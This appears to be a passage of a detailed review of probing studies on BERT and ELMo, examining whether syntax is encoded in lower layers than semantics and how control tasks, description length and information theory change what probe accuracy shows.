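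Gains that are spread across many layers can also raise a task's expected layer. If a task improved by the same amount at every layer, its expected layer would be 12.5, higher than any in the table. A task can therefore rank as late because its gains are scattered, even if no late layer specializes in it. The two tasks with the most spread-out gains are among the three with expected layers above 9. All eight expected layers are in the lower half of the network, although the layer-order view puts semantics in the higher layers. The results support the claim that semantic tasks come later than syntactic ones on average, but they don't show that semantics happens in the upper half.

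The two metrics also point to different layers. For many tasks, the score improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Niu and colleagues later noted that in six of the eight tasks, the largest single improvement came at layer 1. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics that let a probe guess many cases, with only the harder ones requiring higher layers. The largest mixing weights tended to be on, or just after, the last layers that still improved the score. This makes sense if the residual stream carries most of the early information upward, since a probe with access to every layer would then do best with one that has the information for both easy and hard cases.

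At least two measures can be used to locate part-of-speech tagging in BERT-large, and they give different results, around layer 3 and around layer 12. The first is the average layer at which a probe's performance improves, and the second is the average layer the probe reads from, weighted by how heavily it uses each one. Neither is necessarily where BERT computes the information.

Expected layer also leaves out the size of each task's total gain, because the calculation divides by it. About 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before any word had exchanged information with its neighbors, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The expected layer of 3.39 therefore describes only the remaining improvement of under ten points. The improvement was about five points for entities and five times as large for relations.

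### Two sentences that depart from the order

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the layers by comparing the predictions of successive probes. The sentences came from OntoNotes, a collection of texts labeled by hand for five of the eight tasks. Because the earliest probes already predicted so many labels correctly, the researchers used a rule of thumb to pick out ambiguous sentences, and printed a few.

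One example sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Probes given only the lowest layers labeled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probes had identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", meaning defeated. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changed from place to organization, which is correct because the word refers to the city's team. The probes therefore settled the semantic role before the entity type, the reverse of the classical pipeline's order.

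The other sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". China Today is a broadcaster here, but the version of BERT in the study converts text to lower case, which removed the capital letters that would have marked a name. At first the probes labeled "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organization in layers 4 to 5. In layers 6 to 9, the probes began to label the phrase as the agent, meaning the one that blacked out the interview.

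Those three changes follow the pipeline order of part of speech, then entity, then role. But the probes had already produced a full set of answers, including a semantic role, before the changes began, which departs from the pipeline. In classical software, a part-of-speech tag is final by the time later steps use it.

Tenney and colleagues interpret both sentences as cases of BERT using higher-level information to correct lower-level decisions. The timing in the Toronto example fits this interpretation, but it would also fit if the words "playoffs" and "hits" had led to the role and to the team reading independently, with one taking a few layers longer. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to alter the role information inside the model and see whether the entity label still changed.

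It is also unclear whether BERT itself makes these decisions. Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, so a "revision" is a disagreement between two classifiers, one of which had access to more layers than the other. The first label for "toronto" came from a probe with little or no context, which had learned from its training data that the word usually names a place. The experiment doesn't show that BERT first classified the word as a place and later changed that classification.

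### Caution in the text and confidence in the title

Tenney and colleagues call the work exploratory and note that it covers only one encoder, so other models might behave differently. They caution that a probe can't show how a model uses the information the probe finds, and that a pattern may exist even if the probe misses it. They recommend combining this kind of analysis with studies of what models do.

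Their abstract makes stronger claims than the results support, calling the steps of the pipeline "localizable" and referring to "the regions responsible for each step". Only the syntactic tasks turned out to be fairly localizable, and information for the semantic tasks is spread across most of the network. "Responsible" also suggests that the regions carry out the steps, but both metrics measure how well a probe can read the answer. The abstract places entity recognition after parsing, but by expected layer it falls between constituent and dependency parsing. The results section omits entities when it lists the order.

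In a second version of the abstract, on Google's research website, Tenney and colleagues write more carefully that the order "holds on average" and that the encoder "occasionally inverts the order". In the published abstract, they write that the model "can and often does" adjust the pipeline. The difference between "occasionally" and "often" matters for the central claim, because the more often the order changes, the less the model's processing resembles a pipeline. The paper gives no count that would show which word is right, and a handful of sentences chosen for their ambiguity can't show how often the order changes in general.

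The title, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, leaves out the averages and exceptions. "Rediscovers" implies that BERT arrived on its own at the design engineers had used. The researchers supplied the tasks, labels and probes, and found that the probes could perform some tasks using earlier layers than others. This was new and worth knowing, since nobody had compared so many tasks in one model on the same terms. The result is also consistent with a model that works on all the tasks at once and finishes the easier ones first.

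Recent summaries simplify the finding. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes syntactic information as "localised early" and semantic features as appearing at higher layers, then lists later work that complicates this. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes the proposal that "early layers process syntax and later layers process semantics". Neither summary mentions that the semantic tasks were spread over nearly all the layers, or that the 2019 paper's own examples departed from the order.

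## Other studies of BERT's layers and the spread of the claim, 2019 to 2021

The pipeline paper and *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), both from 2019, made the layer-order view widely accepted. The second paper reported that BERT captures surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Three more studies from the same year tested BERT's grasp of grammar, and later authors often cited several of the five together. All five found a good deal of syntax in BERT, but the four that looked at separate layers differed on where it was, and one of them cast doubt on the idea that the upper layers specialize in meaning.

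### Ten tasks in three groups

Jawahar and colleagues tested the 12-layer BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the hidden state of a special token that BERT places before the first word, and trained a separate classifier on it at each layer. Their ten tasks came from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors, and fell into three groups. They repeated the tests on an untrained BERT as a baseline. The last column gives the best layer after subtracting the untrained network's score.

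| Task | Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 | Best layer, untrained score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 | 3 |
| WC | Surface | Which words it contains | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 | 4 |
| TreeDepth | Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 6 |
| TopConst | Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 9 and 10 |
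| BShift | Syntactic | Whether words are out of order | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 9 |
| SubjNum | Semantic | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 9 |
| ObjNum | Semantic | The same for the direct object | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 1 |
| Tense | Semantic | Tense of the main clause | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9 |
| CoordInv | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 9 |
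| SOMO | Semantic | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 12 |

The surface results fit the claim well. Scores on both tasks were highest in layers 3 and 4 and then fell steeply. By layer 12, a probe for sentence length scored 21 points lower on BERT than on the untrained network. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training leads BERT to store more complex information at the expense of simple facts such as length.

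The layer-order view also needs a difference between the syntactic and semantic tasks, and here the evidence is thin. These are the average best layers:

$$\text{Syntactic tasks:}\quad \frac{6+7+9}{3} \approx 7.3$$

$$\text{Semantic tasks:}\quad \frac{6+7+9+9+12}{5} = 8.6$$

$$\text{Semantic tasks without SOMO:}\quad \frac{6+7+9+9}{4} = 7.75$$

The gap is 1.3 layers with SOMO and 0.4 without it, so this one task produces about two-thirds of the difference.

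That alone isn't a reason to discard SOMO, which is arguably the most purely semantic of the ten tasks, because spotting the replaced word requires detecting whether each word makes sense in its sentence. But SOMO is also the task closest to BERT's own training, which involved predicting missing words. The top layer feeds directly into that prediction, so a probe for odd words might do best there even if BERT had no general tendency to encode semantics in its upper layers.

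The gap also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Jawahar and colleagues classify the grammatical number of the main subject as semantic, but elsewhere in the paper they use the number of the verb, which has to match the subject's, as a test of syntax. If the subject-number and object-number tasks were moved to the syntactic group, the averages would be 7.0 for syntax and 10.0 for semantics, a much wider gap. With so few tasks, reasonable decisions about one or two of them can shrink the gap to less than half a layer or widen it to three. Some of the peaks are also very slight. Scores for tense stay between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 upward, so it means little that the highest is at layer 9.

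Subtracting the untrained network's scores doesn't settle the matter. It moves the peak for top-level phrases from layer 7 to a tie between 9 and 10, for subject number from 6 to 9, and for object number from 7 to 1. If these peaks are all correct, and the tie counts as layer 9, the average is exactly 8.0 for both groups. But the result for object number looks like an error, because it implies that the untrained network scored 50.4 at layer 1, about what guessing would give, and then 63.5 at layer 2. Leaving out layer 1 returns the object-number peak to layer 7 and raises the semantic average to 9.2.

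In another experiment in the same paper, Jawahar and colleagues tested how well BERT's layers distinguish types of phrase, which is a syntactic distinction. They took 3,000 short phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, and 500 stretches of text that were not phrases. They sorted the hidden states for these into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the phrase types, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was best at layer 1, at 0.38, and fell to 0.16 by layer 8. They concluded that the lower layers capture phrases and the upper ones dilute that information. In this paper, then, syntax appears both below the surface features and above them, depending on the test.

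### Agreement between subject and verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Researchers call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because it can mislead a model that relies on nearby words.

In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested BERT on such sentences without training a probe. He masked the verb and checked whether BERT scored the correct form higher than the incorrect one. With one to four attractors, BERT-base was right 96% or 97% of the time. To rule out help from word meanings, he also tested nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type. BERT-base still chose correctly in 83% of them. Goldberg had expected a network built on attention to fail these tests and wrote that the results surprised him.

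Jawahar and colleagues extended the test to individual layers. They trained a classifier at each layer to predict whether the verb was singular or plural from the hidden state at the masked position, using sentences from the same collection.

| Attractors | Average distance from subject to verb | Probe's best layer | Probe's score there | BERT-base's own choice, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8 | 95.7 | not reported |
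| 1 | 5.2 | 8 | 75.7 | 97 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8 | 58.7 | 97 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 9 | 50.3 | 96 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 9 | 48.9 | 97 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs its deeper layers to handle long-distance relations. This fits the earlier findings on distance, although the best layer moves only from 8 to 9. The result also puts a purely syntactic task at the same depth as most of their semantic tasks.

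In the last two columns, the best probe did slightly worse than chance on sentences with four attractors, while BERT itself almost always chose the right verb. At layer 1 the probe scored 20%, so it must have been following the attractors. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Goldberg left out some verbs, including "is" and "are". Still, a gap of nearly 50 points suggests that BERT had information about the subject that this probe couldn't extract. If so, the layer where the probe scores highest is weak evidence of where BERT handles agreement.

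### Whole parse trees in the middle layers

Most probes test for one label at a time, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a sentence's hidden states encode its entire parse tree. They used the fact that a tree can be reconstructed, except for the direction of its links, from the number of links between each pair of words. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are neighbors in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" is one link from "was" because it is the subject of that verb.

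The structural probe looks for a way of measuring distance between hidden states that reproduces these counts. It multiplies the difference between two hidden states by a matrix *B* and takes the squared length of the result:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of words *i* and *j*. Training adjusts *B*, and only *B*, to bring these squared lengths as close as possible to the distances in trees that people have drawn:

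$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{\text{tree}}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

The outer sum runs over sentences *s*, and dividing by the square of a sentence's length stops long sentences from dominating. For a new sentence, the researcher calculates all the distances, connects the words by the shortest set of links and compares those links with the human parse. The matrix *B* keeps only part of each hidden state, which also encodes much besides syntax. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, notes that the results stopped improving once *B* reduced the hidden states to about 64 dimensions.

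The probe recovered 79.8% of the links from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large, according to Oliver's Notes, a personal website. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, reports that the best layers for reconstructing the depth of words in the syntax tree are 6 to 9 in BERT-base and 14 to 19 in BERT-large, which are middle layers in both models. In the pipeline paper, the mixing weights for dependencies in BERT-large were centered near these layers, but the expected layer was much lower.

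The study is good evidence that BERT's middle layers contain something very like a parse tree, but it had no semantic task, so it has no bearing on whether BERT processes meaning in later layers.

### Where syntax and semantics peaked together

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed layer-by-layer results of that year. Its co-authors included Yonatan Belinkov and Matthew Peters, who had led the earlier studies of translation systems and ELMo. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for seventeen kinds of task on every layer of six models, including both sizes of BERT.

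Some of their tasks come in pairs, one with syntactic labels and one with semantic labels. Both tasks in a pair have the same format, so they allow a fairer comparison than most. For words, the labels were either parts of speech or semantic tags of the kind Belinkov and colleagues had used on translation encoders. For links between words, the labels came from either a syntactic parse or an analysis of the sentence's meaning.

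| Task | Best layer in BERT-base: syntactic labels | Best layer in BERT-base: semantic labels | Best layer in BERT-large: syntactic labels | Best layer in BERT-large: semantic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling a word | 6 | 6 | 13 and 14 | 13 |
| Deciding whether two words have a link | 9 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Naming the type of link | 8 | 8 | 16 | 15 |

The semantic version did not peak at a higher layer than the syntactic one in any of the three pairs. Using a second collection of texts for the syntactic tasks moved the peaks by at most two layers. The best layer depended more on whether the task concerned one word or two than on whether it concerned grammar or meaning. In BERT-large, accuracy on both kinds of word label fell between the best layer and layer 24, the top layer, by about four points for parts of speech and more than five for semantic tags.

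Coreference is the best evidence that semantics is processed in higher layers than syntax. In BERT-large, coreference accuracy stayed near 75% for most of the network, then rose from 75.9% at layer 17 to 81.1% at layer 21, well above the layers where syntax peaked. In the original ELMo and the four-layer LSTM, however, it was highest for the plain word vectors and fell with every layer. A year earlier, Peters and colleagues had found coreference information near the top of that four-layer LSTM, but they had tested only pronouns. The newer test also included names and other nouns, for which the words themselves are often a good clue.

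For most tasks, the first layer was the most useful in the LSTMs, and layers near the middle were the most useful in the transformers. Liu and colleagues retrained the final word-prediction step of the ELMo-style models on each layer in turn, and found that the layers best suited to predicting words tended to do worst on the linguistic tasks. They explain this as a trade-off in which layers near the output hold less general information about the sentence because they are specialized for predicting words.

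Earlier work had suggested that higher layers might be there to encode meaning. Given their results, Liu and colleagues thought it more likely that some semantic information appears in those layers because it is "incidentally useful" for predicting words. The same explanation would apply to SOMO.

Liu and colleagues' results for tagging and chunking seem to contradict the pipeline paper. Tenney and colleagues had found expected layers below 4 for parts of speech and constituents in BERT-large. In the same model, Liu and colleagues got their best results at layers 13 and 14 for part-of-speech tagging and at layer 14 for chunking. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study summarized its curves. In Liu and colleagues' figures, part-of-speech accuracy rises from 89.8% at layer 0 to 95.6% at layer 4, then slowly to 96.7%. About 84% of the improvement therefore occurs by layer 4, which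 would give a low expected layer even though accuracy peaks in the middle of the network.

The clustering experiment of Jawahar and colleagues also differs from probing because clusters reflect whatever varies most in the hidden states, while a trained probe can pick out a weaker signal. Phrase type may account for much of the variation at layer 1 and only a little at layer 7, yet still be easy for a probe to detect at layer 7, where chunking did best in BERT-base.

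### A consensus and its exceptions

Rogers and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2020 and found "a wide consensus" that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. That consensus covers only syntax, while the layer-order view also covers semantics and places syntax in the lower layers.

Rogers and colleagues listed the exceptions in the same passage. They noted that the evidence on chunking conflicted and that the studies had used different sets of tasks. They thought it unsurprising that Tenney and colleagues had found semantics spread across the whole model, since linguists debate whether meaningless structures can exist. They called Jawahar and colleagues' conclusion "surprising", because only one semantic task did best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then dropped considerably. Readers of the survey could therefore have known in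 2020 that the semantic half of the view was in doubt.

The survey also mistakenly credits Goldberg with finding the best agreement results around layers 8 and 9. Goldberg tested only complete models, and those layers match the results of Jawahar and colleagues, whom the survey cites in the same sentence for their other probing tasks. The mistake makes the consensus look slightly broader than it was, because it counts one paper's evidence twice.

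### What citing papers left out

Other papers repeated the claim with fewer qualifications. The selected examples below show what kinds of change occurred, but they can't show how common those changes were.

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues treated the claim as settled in *TopoAct* (2019), which presents a tool for exploring a network's activity as a branching graph. Citing the pipeline paper by Tenney and colleagues, they write "It is known that" BERT's lower layers deal with local syntax and the basic meanings of words, and its later layers with sentence structure and semantics. Tenney and colleagues had called their work exploratory and had found the semantic tasks hard to localize. *TopoAct* also states that Jawahar and colleagues "established" that syntactic structures are in earlier layers, although their paper places them in the middle layers.

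They then used the claim to interpret their own graphs, some of which fit it only loosely. At layer 3, adjectives split into words for size, such as "bigger", and words for quality, such as "better", which is a difference in meaning. At layer 12, "me" separates from "my", which is at least partly a difference in grammar. The first split is compatible with their wording, which allows for basic word meanings in the lower layers. They emphasized the semantic side of the second. Someone who expected no particular order could have used the same two graphs as evidence against the claim.

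*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) summarizes Jawahar and colleagues as finding that lower layers are better for surface features and higher layers for "syntactic and semantic properties". Another paper cited the same result as support for syntax in early layers. Miaschi and colleagues also tested 68 features themselves, from sentence length to the order of subject and object. When they grouped the features by how well a probe could predict them at each layer, the groups mixed features from different traditional levels of linguistic description. None of the 68 features was semantic, so this result covers only the order of features within form and grammar.

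Some papers combined studies that had measured different things. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) describes a single sequence from phrases to surface features, then syntax, then semantics, and cites Jawahar, Tenney, and Hewitt and Manning in support. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe measured only parse trees, so it can't support the claim about semantics. The paper did keep the important qualification that syntactic information is distributed across all layers.

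Li's 2022 thesis says that the mixing weights in the pipeline paper are higher in the upper layers for more semantic tasks. It gives proto-roles and relations as examples, but those are the two tasks whose weights were nearly uniform. Li then summarizes Jawahar and colleagues without mentioning the problems that the 2020 survey had pointed out, and writes that the layer-by-layer experiments "reach a similar conclusion". His own experiments gave him some independent reason to believe that syntax is processed in lower layers than semantics. When he measured how unexpected a sentence was at each layer of a model, grammatical errors stood out in earlier layers than semantic ones did.

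The finding about the middle layers has held up better than the claim that syntax comes before semantics. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of these, 56 reported where probes for syntax worked best, most commonly in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues add that such studies typically describe syntax as encoded more strongly in those layers, but not only there, and that the line between "middle" and "upper" varies from one study to the next. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in their database, so the agreement largely concerns one family of models.

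Their review contrasts this gradual picture with a "strict pipeline interpretation" that assumes separate functional modules, and cites Jawahar and colleagues as the example. But Jawahar and colleagues reported which of BERT's layers gave a probe the best scores, and never described those layers as modules.

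## What a probe's accuracy shows: control tasks and information theory, 2019 to 2021

Almost all the evidence for the layer-order view up to 2019 came from comparing probe accuracies between layers. The comparison works only if a probe's score reflects the hidden states more than the probe itself. But a probe could score high largely by learning which tag each word usually has. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried to separate the two contributions and found that different measures could rank the same two layers in opposite orders.

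### A task that a probe can only memorize

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing each probe on a second task with no linguistic content. This control task assigns a random label to each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), and the word keeps that label in every sentence.

| Word type | Real tag in "The dogs run" | Real tag in "The run was long" | Control label in both |
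|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | – | preposition |
| run | verb | noun | number |
| was | – | verb | noun |
| long | – | adjective | noun |

The real tag of "run" differs between the sentences, but its control label stays the same. No rule connects the control labels, so learning that "The" is a "verb" doesn't help with "dogs". A probe can get them right only if it can identify the word from its hidden state and has memorized that word's label. It can only guess the label of a word that never occurred in training.

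Selectivity is the difference between the two scores. Suppose a probe tags all four words of "The run was long" correctly, and a probe of the same design trained on the control labels gets two right. The selectivity is 100 − 50 = 50 points.

Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of the *Wall Street Journal* collection and drew the control labels in proportion to the real tags' frequencies. These are their results, in percent, for ELMo's first layer.

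| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally good at tagging, but the second is far better at memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point and memorization by 12 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, switches off random parts of it during training. Adding it lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the common probes with hundreds of hidden units had much more capacity than they needed.

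A control accuracy of 92.8% shows that the larger probe could have tagged many words from memory, but not that it did. Its errors give a hint of what it did. It often mislabeled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found signs of a proper noun and signs of a plural separately in the hidden state, and combined them into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make.

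### ELMo's two layers change places

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a baseline, a network with random weights that processed ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracies in this table are calculated from the other two columns, and all figures are for the linear probe.

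| Hidden states | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity, so the ranking of the layers depends on the measure.

The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where the score drops by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2. Word identity is evidently harder to recover from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang point out that word identity is also a strong clue to part of speech, and that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors. A probe on layer 1 may therefore predict part of speech slightly better only because word identity is easier to recover there. If so, the accuracies are weak evidence about which layer better represents parts of speech. Hewitt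 and Liang left that question open.

Selectivity doesn't settle the question either. A layer that lost 5 points of tagging accuracy and 10 points of control accuracy would gain 5 points of selectivity, despite being a worse source of grammatical information. Selectivity is more convincing when used to compare ELMo with the untrained network. Layer 2's tagging accuracy was only slightly higher than the untrained network's, but its probe had much less access to word identity, so it must have been using something that ELMo had learned.

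The second task was to find the word that each word depends on in the parse. In the control version, each word type had one fixed attachment, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective than layer 1 with every probe on both tasks, but their table shows the reverse for the simpler of the two dependency probes, whose selectivity was 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2. That probe's accuracy was also five points higher at layer 1.

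### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their description of the task, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a text, but only Alice has the correct tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the tags follow from the hidden states by a simple rule, she can send the rule and a few corrections.

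The rule here is a probe. When the probe gives the correct tag a probability of *p*, sending that tag costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. With no probe at all, each of 45 tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Bob also needs the probe, so its weights count toward the total:

$$L = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

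Here $x_i$ is a hidden state, $y_i$ its label, θ the probe's weights and $L_{\text{param}}(\theta)$ the number of bits needed to send them. Voita and Titov used a refinement called the variational code, which spends fewer bits on weights that don't have to be exact and prunes units the probe doesn't need.

Their second method, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that grow until the data run out:

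$$L^{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 p_{\theta_{j-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$B_1$ to $B_S$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first one, *K* is the number of possible labels, and $\theta_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. The code is short if a probe can learn the task from few examples.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two large hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

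| ELMo layer | Tagging accuracy | Tagging code | Control accuracy | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 163 | 96.3 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 85 | 91.9 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 103 | 89.4 | 612 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels took 64% more bits. The extra bits went toward describing a larger probe. After pruning, the tagging probe on layer 1 kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 272 and 260.

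Voita and Titov trained the tagging probe from five random starting points. From one, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2, at 97.48% against 97.31%. From another, layer 2 was more accurate, at 97.48% against 97.38%. A study that trained each probe only once could therefore have reported either order. The code lengths hardly varied across starting points, and layer 2 always needed clearly more bits than layer 1.

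Description length therefore restores the original order of the two layers and makes the gap easier to see. Hewitt and Liang's worry still applies, however, because a probe that can easily identify each word will also compress the tags more easily. Layer 1 could therefore have the shorter code for the same reason that it had the higher accuracy.

Voita and Titov also ran seven of the edge-probing tasks that Tenney and colleagues had used. The last two columns of this table give the change in code length from layer 1 to layer 2, calculated from their rounded figures. A positive number means the task is harder using layer 2 than using layer 1.

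| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Change in variational code | Change in online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 97.5 | +21% | +13% |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 85.1 | +19% | +19% |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 92.8 | +18% | +11% |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 90.2 | +19% | +16% |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 92.2 | +13% | +8% |
| Entities | 95.0 | 95.3 | +11% | −4% |
| Relations | 75.2 | 77.0 | +5% | −2% |

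Measured by the variational code, ELMo's layer 1 gives a shorter code than layer 2 for every task, including the semantic ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ELMo encodes meaning in its upper layer. The results are consistent with a weaker version of the layer-order view, because code length increases less from layer 1 to layer 2 for coreference, entities and relations than for the three syntactic tasks, though semantic roles don't fit even this version. In an untrained network, the two layers had almost identical code lengths on every task, so the differences in ELMo must come from its training.

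### Why later layers can't add information

A more radical criticism came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a property. Information theory has a standard definition of that quantity, called mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

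$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property *T*, such as a word's part of speech, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation *R* is known. A probe's error gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. Contrary to the usual advice, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. In this view, the distinction between a representation that encodes the property and a probe that has merely learned the task is a false one.

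The trouble for claims about layers comes from a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality: processing data can lose information about something but never add any. Let *S* be the sentence and $H_\ell$ the full set of hidden states after layer ℓ, one for every token. Each set is calculated from the one before, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;H_0) \ge I(T;H_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;H_L)$$

If no two sentences produce the same final hidden states, then some function *g* turns those states back into the sentence. Applying *g* is also processing, so it can't add information:

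$$I(T;H_L) \ge I(T;g(H_L)) = I(T;S)$$

The chain now begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms must be equal. Each layer therefore contains exactly as much information about syntax and semantics as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument for BERT's output, but it applies equally to each layer. A claim that syntax is in the lower layers therefore has to be about how easily the information can be extracted, not how much of it there is.

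However, the inequality applies to the whole set of hidden states, and most probes receive only one or two of them. A single token's vector can still gain information through attention. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and could be a verb elsewhere. Its vector has no information about its neighbors before the first layer and can have some afterward, so a rise in probe accuracy across layers can be a real gain in information.

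Pimentel and colleagues assume that every token's vector is unique to its sentence and position, because there are infinitely many possible vectors and two are extremely unlikely to coincide. Under that assumption, one vector is enough to identify the whole sentence, and an ideal probe could extract any property of any word from it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a similar result for GPT-style models. With probability one, different texts give different vectors for the last token, both before training and after any number of training steps. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two texts with the same vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, and rounding the numbers in a model can break the guarantee. In GPT-style models, only the last token's vector can identify the entire text,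 because the vectors of earlier tokens don't depend on the text that follows them.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered texts exactly from a layer's hidden states. Their algorithm works from left to right, running possible next tokens through the model and checking whether the hidden state matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem in GPT-2, notes that the hidden states determine the text in principle and the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. An ideal probe would need something like the language model itself, and researchers never train such probes.

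Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed the limits of real probes. They compared a version of BERT trained on many languages with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech started at 3.61 bits, and their probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. In Basque, for instance, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. In theory BERT can never do worse, since its vectors also identify the word, but the probes had too little data to extract all the information in them. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction, though they did not attempt one.

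### Usable information and conditional probing

One definition already existed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) limits the predictor to a chosen family of functions 𝒱, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average error that any function in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

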